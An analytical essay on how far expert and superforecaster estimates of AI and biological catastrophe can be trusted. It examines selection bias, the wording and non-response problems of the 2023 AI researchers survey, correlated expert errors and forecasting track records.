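Either selection or secrecy could explain why estimates like Ord's are higher than the published arguments justify. People in biosecurity avoid publishing details that might help an attacker, so some of their reasons may never appear in print, and outsiders can't tell whether those unpublished reasons exist. As Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out, no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet, so informed people still disagree about how much to worry.

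No survey of biosecurity specialists is comparable to the ones on AI, and the existing evidence is mixed. As Williams explains, the tournament's published pathogen forecasts come from its final survey. They therefore probably leave out most of the experts who dropped out. The organisers asked the same questions at the start, so they could check whether the experts who left were initially less worried than those who stayed.

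Later studies show less sign of selection. Biology and biosecurity experts gave about the same probability as superforecasters for a human-caused epidemic in 2028. In the trial of AI help with laboratory work, virologists made higher forecasts of novices' performance than biosecurity experts did, although people rarely become virologists because they fear bioterrorism. If selection inflates biosecurity specialists' estimates, it may do so mainly for the largest disasters, where there is least evidence to correct them.

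### Following people into the field

To separate selection from learning, researchers would need to know what people believed before they joined the field. They could ask several thousand students of biology and machine learning for their estimates, then ask again five years later. Suppose the median is then 6.6% among those who joined the field and still 0.9% among those who didn't. On a logarithmic scale, about 86% of that gap existed beforehand if the joiners' median started at 5%, but only about 14% if it started at 1.2%.

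Even that wouldn't fully measure *k*. Some students will have studied the arguments before choosing a career, so part of the early gap may come from knowledge. And people who become more worried after joining may be copying their colleagues. A fellowship with more qualified applicants than places could admit people by lottery and follow both those admitted and those turned away, which would show whether joining changes opinions. To test whether knowledge caused the change, researchers could have some people study the same material without joining the community, and check whether those who became more worried also got better at predicting things like the results of safety tests on new models.

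The closest existing evidence is the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which the sceptics' median estimate barely changed after weeks of studying the case for concern. This suggests exposure to the arguments doesn't by itself make people as worried as those in the field. But the organisers chose these people because they were sceptical, and undecided students might respond differently.

Fellowship organisers could begin cheaply by asking all applicants to estimate the risk, then asking both accepted and rejected applicants again a few years later. They should ask for the first estimates only after choosing the fellows, so that applicants have no reason to exaggerate their worry.

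## Can surveys of AI researchers be trusted when few reply and wording matters?

Surveys of AI researchers should avoid much of the selection effect that makes risk specialists' estimates hard to interpret, because most AI researchers didn't choose their field out of fear of a catastrophe. The best-known survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. But in 2023 about 85% of the researchers it contacted didn't reply, and the answers from those who did depended on the wording of the question.

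### Who received the survey and who answered

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found about 21,800 names and 18,459 working email addresses, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. In a pilot, people offered $50 replied much more often than people offered nothing, so they offered everyone $50 or an equivalent reward for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

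To keep the survey short, Grace and her colleagues put most questions to a random fraction of respondents, which is why far fewer than 2,778 people answered most of them.

The 2023 round appears to be the latest with published results. AI Impacts ran another in 2024, and Grace (2025) wrote in *FAQ*, a reply to the survey's critics, that the results were coming soon. They were still unpublished in March 2026, when the creator of a prediction market about them, Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024), decided to extend its deadline. An official who uses ESPAI today is therefore relying on opinions from three years ago.

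### Three wordings of one question

Nearly every respondent answered one of three questions about the worst outcomes. The first asked for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent ...". The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third added "within the next 100 years" to the first. The medians and means come from the preprint of the same paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

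| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction. People might also use AI deliberately to build a weapon, for example. If *A* is extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and *B* is the same outcome from loss of control, then every case of *B* is also a case of *A*, so

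P(*B*) ≤ P(*A*)

No individual broke this rule, because each person saw only one wording. But Grace and her colleagues assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups should have held nearly the same beliefs, and the median for the narrower event was still twice as high. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, because the means differ by 3.2 percentage points, about 2.7 times the standard error of that difference, and the medians in 2022 were also 5% and 10%. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the disaster easier to imagine, and some people who read only about "AI advances" never thought of losing control.

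The medians make this effect look larger than it is. People like round numbers, so few answer 7% or 8%. The share answering at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, but because it passed half, the median jumped from 5% to 10%.

An official using the first median could justify spending up to 0.5% of the loss on a safeguard that removes 10% of the risk, or up to 1% using the second. The limits would be 1.6% and 1.9% using the means, which are higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. The choice between median and mean therefore matters more here than the choice of wording.

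The 100-year deadline made little difference. Respondents may expect nearly all the danger to come within a century, or they may have paid little attention to the deadline.

A fourth question allows a comparison within the same group of people. Every respondent divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median for the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. The low mean is odd because respondents had to assume that such machines would exist, which should raise the risk if anything, and because "extremely bad" sounds at least as broad as extinction or permanent disempowerment. Having to divide 100% among five outcomes may have lowered the highest answers.

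Wording had a bigger effect on when people expected these machines to become feasible. Half the respondents saw a list of probabilities and gave a number of years for each, while the other half saw a list of periods and gave a probability for each. The first group put a 50% chance 17 years away, in 2040, and the second put it 34 years away, in 2057.

Grace and her colleagues combined the two formats to get a date of 2047 for machines that can do every task. When they asked about machines that can do every job, the date was 2116, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job. If the danger begins only once such machines exist, differences like these could move much of the risk into or out of the period that a safeguard covers.

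### Skipped questions and unanswered invitations

Survey answers can be missing because people skip questions or never reply to the invitation. Skipping was rare in 2023. About 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that if everyone who skipped were less worried than everyone who answered, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers, which is still 5%. The 2022 survey is less reassuring because only 73% of its respondents finished.

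Another 492 people opened the 2023 survey and left without answering anything. They could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given loss of control less than a 10% chance, counting them would lower the share giving at least 10% from 51% to 43%.

The unanswered invitations are a much bigger problem. Let *r* be the response rate and *s* the share of respondents who gave at least 10%. If none of the non-respondents would have given 10% or more, the share among everyone invited is

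*rs* = 0.15 × 0.51 ≈ 8%

and if all of them would have, it is

*rs* + (1 − *r*) ≈ 93%

The usual margin of error for a sample of 661 is about four percentage points either way, but it covers only random sampling error. With a response rate *r* of 15%, the distance between the two extremes is 1 − *r*, or 85 percentage points. Surveying ten times as many people at the same response rate would not narrow it.

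The lower figure is still useful to the official. Across all three wordings, about 1,200 researchers gave the outcome in their question at least a 10% chance, so worry about extinction or disempowerment extends beyond a handful of people in the field, whatever the non-respondents think.

Neither extreme is likely, so a milder assumption is more useful. Suppose worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least 10%, are *k* times as likely to reply as the rest. If a share *t* of everyone invited is worried, the share among respondents will be

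*s* = *kt* / (*kt* + 1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

If half the respondents are worried and *k* is 3, then only a quarter of the people invited are worried. The same formula gives the following for the 51%.

| Worried researchers' reply rate, relative to others' | Share of all invited who are worried |
|---|---|
| Half as high | 68% |
| Equal | 51% |
| Twice as high | 34% |
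| Three times as high | 26% |
| Five times as high | 17% |

With an overall response rate of 15%, a *k* of 3 would mean roughly 30% of worried researchers and 10% of the others replied. That gap would be bigger than any Grace and colleagues found when they looked up public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. The largest difference they found was that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. But researchers' opinions about AI could affect whether they reply to a survey about it more than their employer does.

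A much smaller gap in reply rates would overturn the survey's best-known finding, that most AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of something as bad as extinction. On the question every respondent answered, 58% gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. If they were more than about 1.4 times as likely to reply as the rest, they would be a minority of the researchers invited. The claim that a sizeable minority give at least 10% is safer, since it holds even if *k* is 3.

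### What the critics say, and how Grace replies

At least one researcher clearly declined the survey because of his views. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, says that he read the questions and decided not to take part. He thought many were written from the perspective of people who expect AI to cause doom, and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. The question about long-run outcomes included that assumption, but the three extinction questions don't state it.

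Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted answering the survey because it asked about extinction without specifying how AI would cause it. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she generally does when strangers email her asking for more work. She suspects such surveys attract junior people and those keen to make their voices heard.

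Mitchell is right that senior researchers replied less often. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. But 59% of those who did reply gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance, close to the 58% among all respondents. Among people with 20 years or more in their field, the figure was lower, at 48%. Mitchell also notes that the organisers left out the main conferences on AI ethics. No adjustment for non-response can fix that, because people who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

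Grace replies that the invitation gave people little reason to decide whether to respond based on their views. It described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Some recipients may have recognised the organisers or followed the links to earlier surveys. But when she tried different combinations of logos on the 2022 invitations, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's, the response rates were similar.

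Grace accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but thinks there were too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave loss of control at least a 10% chance and the official discarded their answers, about 45% of the remaining respondents would still have given it at least 10%.

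Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about those impacts. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. People who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of strong opinions about it, so it is hard to argue that AI safety enthusiasts produced the 5% figure.

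It doesn't deal with people like Dietterich, who have thought about the subject and refuse to answer. Grace knows of only a few. In 2024 the organisers gave non-respondents a link for explaining why they had declined. Two of the 12 people who used it said they worried that such research would feed advocacy for slowing AI progress, or draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both therefore seem to be less concerned about extinction.

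Twelve answers from tens of thousands of invitations are very weak evidence. Grace takes them to suggest that opinion might explain about 10% of refusals, but doubts the share is that high. If 10% of non-respondents did not reply because they thought the risk was small, and the rest resembled the respondents, the 51% would fall to about 47%.

Some of the bias runs the other way. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to reply, and those who replied gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for people from Europe and North America.

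Critics also object that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace answers that such funding is easy to find, and that much of it was spent on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

The 5% median among people who had barely considered the subject supports Grace's position on selection bias, but it also makes the figure less valuable as expert opinion. Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and Grace says the answers are rough estimates. She still thinks people who write 5% mean roughly that, since someone who meant one in a million would more naturally round to 0% or 1%. However, one experiment with the public found far lower estimates when it used a different format.

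### Asking the people who didn't answer

The most direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom tried this after a 2012–2013 survey of AI researchers (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2016).

Grace and her colleagues instead relied on public information about non-respondents, which covered things like gender, region and citations, not opinions.

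A better follow-up would offer a few hundred randomly chosen non-respondents much more than $50, an approach Grace has suggested for estimating the bias. If 60% of them answered, the official would have evidence about 66% of the people invited, 15% from the original survey and 51% from the follow-up. The gap between the extreme cases would shrink from 85 percentage points to 34, apart from sampling error. Comparing the two sets of answers would also give a rough estimate of *k*.

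### When only 3% name existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey from University College London, seems to contradict ESPAI. In June and July 2024, the team invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers and offered no payment. About 7.6% started the survey, and the analysis covers 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited.

One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer, only 3.4% named existential risk. Malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9%, misinformation at 8.8% and the effect on jobs at 7.1%. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention that long-term, speculative risks receive.

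The 3.4% depends partly on how they sorted the answers. Their separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) both overlap with what ESPAI asked about. Since one answer could fall into several categories, the three together cover at most 8.4% of answers, which is still a small minority.

An official who dismisses ESPAI for its response rate can't then rely on this survey, because its response rate was lower. Only 3.7% of the people invited answered the question about their main worry, so the share of all invitees who would name existential risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%, depending on how the rest would have answered.

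Even if everyone had replied, both results could reflect sincere answers. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will eventually cause extinction and a 95% chance that it will spread false information at the next election. Asked for one main worry, she may well name false information because it is likelier and more immediate. If every researcher ranked extinction second, nobody would name it. Another researcher might give extinction only a 0.5% chance and still name it, because the loss would be so great. A ranking of worries therefore can't supply either end of a range of probabilities.

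ESPAI's own respondents show the same pattern. Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much concern 11 scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe from a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh for extreme concern. Yet the median respondent put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 5% or more.

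The London result raises doubt about how firmly researchers hold such figures. A 5% chance of killing more than eight billion people amounts to over 400 million expected deaths. If researchers had thought that through, more than 3.4% of them might have named it as their main worry. Some respondents may write 5% to mean that a risk is small but real. An official can take such answers as evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but shouldn't let a safeguard depend on whether their median is 4% or 5%.

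## How many independent opinions do the experts add up to?

Even if all 18,459 researchers whom Grace and her colleagues could reach had answered ESPAI, the official wouldn't have 18,459 independent pieces of evidence. Many of those researchers took similar courses, read the same papers and watched the same models improve. If something they share is misleading, they will be wrong in the same way.

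In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines someone who cheats in a logic exam by looking at the answers of two neighbours, Beth and Chad, who each get five questions in six right. After seeing Beth's answer, the cheat should be about 83% confident in it. If Chad worked separately and gave the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong. Both being right is 25 times as likely (5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36, against 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36), so the cheat's confidence should rise to 25/26, or about 96%. If Chad copied Beth, his answer adds no evidence and the cheat should stay at 83%.

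### A thousand experts who are worth three

Most experts neither copy one another nor work in complete isolation. Let each of *n* experts give an estimate equal to the truth plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The average of the *n* estimates then has an error variance of

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

while the average of *m* fully independent experts would have one of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives

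*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

which is the effective number of independent experts. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, who found that the upper limits on the precision of such information "tend to be remarkably low". As *n* grows, *m* approaches 1/ρ and never passes it.

| Experts consulted | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 | Worth if ρ = 0.6 |
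|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

With ρ at 0.3, the first ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and the next 990 add only about 0.6.

The formula needs the correlation between experts' errors, which can be much lower than the correlation between their judgments. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite average correlations between judgments that are much higher than 0.3: 0.60 among *Time* magazine staff forecasting its page sales, 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. Good experts agree partly because they are tracking the same truth. If the truth varies from case to case with three times the variance of the errors, judgments will correlate at 0.75 even when the errors are independent. An official who put these published figures straight into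 the formula would undervalue the experts.

Consulting people from another discipline helps more than adding people from the same one. Suppose the errors of 1,000 AI researchers correlate at 0.3, so that together they count as about 3.3 independent experts. Suppose also that five people from another discipline are just as reliable, and that their errors correlate at 0.3 with one another but not with the researchers' errors. These five count as 2.3 independent experts, so adding them raises the total to 5.6. Adding another 1,000 AI researchers instead would raise it from 3.326 to 3.329.

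To get this benefit, the official has to average each group separately and then combine the averages. Pooling all 1,005 answers would give the newcomers half a percent of the weight and leave the total at about 3.4 independent opinions.

The five newcomers don't have to be as accurate as the researchers. If their errors have four times the variance, they still add about 0.6 to the total. The two groups' errors can also be slightly correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, the total is still 4.4. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result from 1978, when Robin Hogarth showed that adding experts who lower a group's average correlation helps more than adding the most accurate individuals. But a low correlation isn't good in itself. In Broomell and Budescu's model, random noise in experts' answers also lowers the correlation, so a group may look independent because its members are careless.

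### Does a borrowed belief count for anything?

Philosophers disagree about whether opinions that depend on one another add any evidence. Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, argues that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence". A handful of people who reach a belief separately may be better evidence for it than many millions who got it from each other.

Kelly quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Cohen couldn't believe this was an accident. Kelly thinks it can be reasonable for students to follow their teachers, since a student with a good teacher may be right more often that way. But the student's belief doesn't add evidence to the teacher's. The gap between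 MIRI's and OpenAI's staff in the 2021 survey looks similar. If colleagues persuaded one another, their answers amount to far fewer independent opinions than there were respondents.

Jennifer Lackey disagrees. Christensen and Lackey (2013), in the *Introduction* to a book on disagreement, say her chapter attacks the assumption that several equally qualified people count for more than one only if their beliefs are independent. As Barnett explains her argument, Chad might check Beth's answer before copying it, or at least make sure she is good at logic. The cheat then learns something from Chad's agreement with her. If Chad copies blindly, he is irrational and therefore less qualified than Beth, so the cheat can ignore him without a special principle about dependence.

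Barnett accepts that checking counts but thinks the principle survives. In his example, millions of people determine a chicken's sex from its strut, and one person uses its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If the millions say the chicken is male and the one person says it is female, an onlooker should think male and female equally likely, because anyone who knows one of the millions' answers can completely predict the rest. This holds even though the millions are rational and competent and may never have met.

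For Barnett, then, the test is whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Chad catches half of Beth's mistakes and never changes her correct answers. They will then agree on ten right answers for every wrong one, so his agreement raises the cheat's confidence from 83% to about 91%.

Barnett has the better of this argument, I think the chickens show, but Lackey's point about checking matters more in practice.

 

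As with Goldman's test, a researcher's support for a borrowed argument is stronger evidence the more likely they would have been to reject the argument if it were bad. Agreement between opponents is therefore stronger evidence than agreement between allies. Barnett shows that when two reliable people tend to disagree, their agreement can count for more than that of two independent people. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. Their agreement is better evidence than the same answers from 22 people who already shared an outlook.

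### When the shared evidence is misleading

People can also make the same mistakes without any contact with each other. *Independent Opinions?* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2013) gives the example of jurors who are more lenient on sunny days. Even if an observer knows that the defendant is innocent, one juror's vote still helps predict another's, because each vote is a clue to the weather.

This undermines a famous argument for trusting large groups. Under the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are each right more than half the time and their votes are independent once the truth is fixed, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann object that voters usually share causes other than the truth, above all their evidence. They assume instead that votes are independent once both the truth and all the common causes are fixed. A problem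 is then "easy" if the evidence supports the right answer and "hard" if it misleads. For example, doctors who all rely on the same false pregnancy test result face a hard problem.

In their version, the majority of a very large group gets only the easy problems right. Suppose 70% of problems are easy, and each person is right 80% of the time on those and 20% of the time on the rest. Then one person is right 62% of the time, the majority of a group of three 66%, and the majority of a very large group 70%.

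A large group can even do worse than one of its members. If 60% of problems are easy and the rest are hard, and each person gets 99% of the easy ones right but only 40% of the hard ones, then one person is right on about 75% of all problems. The majority vote of a very large group is right on only 60%.

The theorem covers questions with a right and a wrong answer, such as whether the risk is above the official's 4% threshold. Much of the evidence on AI takeover comes from existing models. If that evidence makes the risk from far more capable systems look too high or too low, surveying more researchers will only produce a firmer majority for the wrong answer.

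### Estimating the correlation without any outcomes

To calculate ρ, the official would need to know the experts' errors, and no catastrophe has occurred to measure them against. The official can't work them out from the experts' answers either, because each error has a part shared by the whole group, with variance ρσ², as well as a private part, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². If the shared part triples everyone's estimate, the ratios between the estimates stay the same, so nobody can detect it by comparing the estimates.

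Comparing two groups gives a little information about ρ. The XPT's AI experts and superforecasters gave medians of 3% and 0.38% for AI extinction, a gap of 0.9 powers of ten. Private errors should mostly cancel within each group, so a gap that size suggests at least one group has a shared error. If the groups' shared errors are independent and equally variable, the square of the gap should average 2ρσ², which puts ρσ² at about 0.4. If estimates within each group also have a standard deviation of one power of ten, (1 − ρ)σ² is 1 and ρ is about 0.29. But a single gap is consistent with any ρ from about 0.1 to nearly 1, and this method misses any error that both groups share.

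Short-range questions let us compare forecasters' actual errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the median XPT forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That couldn't have happened if everyone had made the same mistakes, so ρ was well below 1 on those questions.

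Estimating ρ is harder. If two forecasters each give a 10% chance to something that then happens, both are off by 90 percentage points, even if 10% was a sensible forecast. The shared outcome makes their errors correlate, even without a shared mistake. Errors in short-range forecasts may also have different causes from errors about extinction. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

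Still, short-range results can reveal errors that both groups share. In the studies of AI and biology, experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on the virology test and overestimated it in the laboratory trial. So the official shouldn't assume that the two groups' errors are independent.

Shared citations are easy to count, but they measure experts' exposure to the same work rather than whether they make the same errors. A critic who cites Toby Ord's book to refute it shares a source with Ord's admirers. Experts can also depend on the same evidence without citing the same work. In Broomell and Budescu's model, if two experts each rely on a different piece of evidence and the two pieces correlate at 0.8, the experts' judgments will also correlate at 0.8 in the absence of noise. Two histories of a secret weapons programme could easily be that closely correlated if they drew on the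 same few witnesses.

Similar written reasons are weak evidence too. XPT teammates spent months in discussion, so they may have picked up each other's wording without changing their estimates. In the 2023 project, each side could list the other's best arguments and still disagreed. Someone who took a number from a colleague can also write original reasons for it afterwards.

The official could guess ρ. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, found that people's direct estimates of correlations varied less than estimates derived by other methods, and that experience and training helped somewhat. But their experiments dealt with correlations between variables, and nobody has experience of how experts' errors about extinction correlate. It would be safer to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

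### What the forecasters had all read

The XPT's organisers gave participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk. Four were 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6% at the first stage and 3% at the last, so the list may have pulled their answers towards 5%.

One participant, who gave 22%, suspected that many others treated Ord's 10% and a similar figure from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith as the highest answers they could respectably give. Another recalled that about an eighth of their group had redone Carlsmith's calculation with their own numbers. But the superforecasters ended at 0.38%, so the list didn't determine everyone's answer.

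Even a moderate pull would matter. Suppose each expert gives 40% of the weight to a shared reference figure and 60% to their own reasoning, on a logarithmic scale. If the figure and each person's reasoning are equally error-prone and independent, then

ρ = 0.4² / (0.4² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.31

and a thousand such experts are worth little more than three. With 20% of the weight on the reference figure, ρ falls to about 0.06 and the limit rises to 17.

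A future tournament could measure this weight by randomly splitting the participants into two halves and giving one half a list with figures ten times as high as the other's. If that half's forecasts were 2.5 times as high, the weight would be about 40%, because 10^0.4 is about 2.5.

Withholding the list wouldn't make the experts independent. Many arguments about AI takeover go back to a few early authors, notably the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. Writers on biological weapons return to a few cases, such as the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo. Ord and Thorstad draw opposite lessons from both of these, so shared cases don't force people to agree, but a shared method can make agreement much more predictable. Several XPT teams started from a similar historical rate of severe pandemics, and if they calculated it from the same outbreaks, their estimates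 were far from independent.

AI forecasters may add even less independent opinion. The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard launched in 2026, shows several models' forecasts of catastrophic risks, but the models share much of their training data. That data probably includes experts' published forecasts, so the models' forecasts may partly repeat opinions the official has already counted.

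### Close agreement and wide bounds

An official might set bounds by looking at how much the experts disagree. This works badly when their errors correlate, because the disagreement reflects only their private errors. If *s* is the standard deviation of the estimates in a large group, the standard error of their average is approximately

*s* × √(ρ / (1 − ρ))

Suppose the experts' estimates centre on 5%, and about two-thirds of them are within a factor of three or so of that, which makes *s* half a power of ten. The official sees the same answers whatever ρ is, but the range they justify depends heavily on ρ.

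| Correlation between errors | One standard error either side of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | Almost exactly 5% |
| 0.1 | 3.4% to 7.3% |
| 0.3 | 2.4% to 10.6% |
| 0.6 | 1.2% to 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.5% to 50% |

If the experts' errors were independent, the official could be confident that the risk was above the 4% threshold. But with a correlation of even 0.1 between their errors, the range would include 4%. A range of one standard error on either side of the estimate covers the truth only about two-thirds of the time, so cautious bounds would be wider.

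Discussion can make the problem worse. If experts in a Delphi survey move towards the middle without learning anything new, *s* shrinks but the error they share does not, so bounds based on their final answers would be narrower without justification. Organisers should therefore record estimates before participants see reference figures or talk to one another, and publish them alongside the final ones.

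## Does a good forecasting record carry over to unprecedented events?

If a thousand experts can provide only about as much information as three independent ones, the official might do better to consult a few people who have often been right. Superforecasters have a long public record of accuracy. But that record comes from questions about the next few months, mostly in international politics, and nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes that have never happened.

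### How people become superforecasters

Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a tournament in which five teams forecast hundreds of world events. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers online. Each year its leaders, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, picked the most accurate 2%, called them superforecasters and grouped them into teams. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) credits the win to this practice and to training, incentives for rigorous thinking and better ways of combining forecasts.

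Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, reports that about 70% of superforecasters, the top 2% in a given year, kept their status the following year. Luck alone would have kept about 2%, though some of each year's group will have been lucky. Superforecasters were also more accurate 300 days ahead than ordinary forecasters were 100 days ahead. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are partly discovered and partly created, and attributes some of their success to their surroundings. An official who consults one superforecaster working alone may therefore get less accurate forecasts than the tournament results suggest.

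The questions usually concerned events between a month and a year away, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone in 2013. The organisers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would be between 10% and 90%. According to Williams, the XPT's superforecasters had earned that label in this project or in later short-range tournaments.

Scores on such questions are a poor measure of skill with tiny probabilities. Under the quadratic penalty described earlier, forecasting *p* when the true chance is *q* adds (*p* − *q*)² to the expected penalty. An error of ten percentage points adds 0.01. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%, and experts put it at 0.35%. If the experts were right, the superforecasters' error would add only 0.000012, less than 1/800 as much. A forecaster could therefore reach the top 2% without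 being able to tell a 1 in 10,000 chance from a 1 in 300 chance.

### Reasons to trust them on rare events, and reasons not to

Superforecasters are well calibrated, meaning events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. They also tend to start from base rates, the frequency of similar events in the past. Kokotajlo reports that when forecasters explained their reasoning, using comparison classes was the only technique from their training that was correlated with significantly better forecasts. Superforecasters' careers don't depend on the risk being large, and they didn't enter a field because they feared that risk. An AI takeover would also involve a struggle with governments and armies, which is closer to their usual subject than to an AI engineer's.

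Superforecasters don't treat events that have never happened as impossible. No biological weapon is known to have killed 100,000 people. Williams reports that the median biological risk expert in the XPT expected zero such attacks by 2050, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.15 attacks by states and 0.038 by other groups.

A base rate is only a starting point. Several XPT teams calculated from history that a natural pathogen had a 20% to 24% chance of killing more than 1% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The superforecasters' median was 3.63%, about a sixth of that, and the biological risk experts' was 8.14%, a little over a third. Both groups went lower mainly because they expected modern medicine to help. We can't tell from a record on one-year political questions which adjustment was better.

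AI takeover has no historical rate that forecasters could start from and then lower. They can use the record of past predictions about AI, which for decades overestimated progress, but anyone who relied on that record in 2022 would have underestimated the progress that followed. Superforecasters often lack the technical knowledge to notice when a historical comparison no longer applies.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, provides some evidence about longer horizons. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. By 2022 he could score all the answers. Specialists were more accurate on nuclear weapons, with an average penalty of 0.034 compared with 0.057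 for generalists. On borders, specialists averaged 0.097 and generalists 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance.

The specialists also overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons less than the generalists did, which is weak evidence against the suspicion that people who study a danger always exaggerate it. But only four specialists in nuclear weapons took part in 1988 and 11 in 1997, and the generalists weren't superforecasters. Forecasters had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of the answers were zero, so the study can't measure anyone's skill at forecasting probabilities below 10%. Tetlock and colleagues also rescored the forecasts against hypothetical histories. The specialists' advantage grew in one where Iran had acquired the bomb and disappeared in one where there had been a nuclear war, so a single unprecedented event could have changed the verdict on whose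 judgment to trust.

### What the tournament's early results showed

Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 XPT questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

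The overall tie hides a difference on AI. These are the probabilities the two groups had given to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
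| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Faster improvement in language models could have produced all four outcomes, so they weren't independent. Counted as a single surprise, they favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 2.5 to 1. If they had been independent, they would favour it by about 65 to 1.

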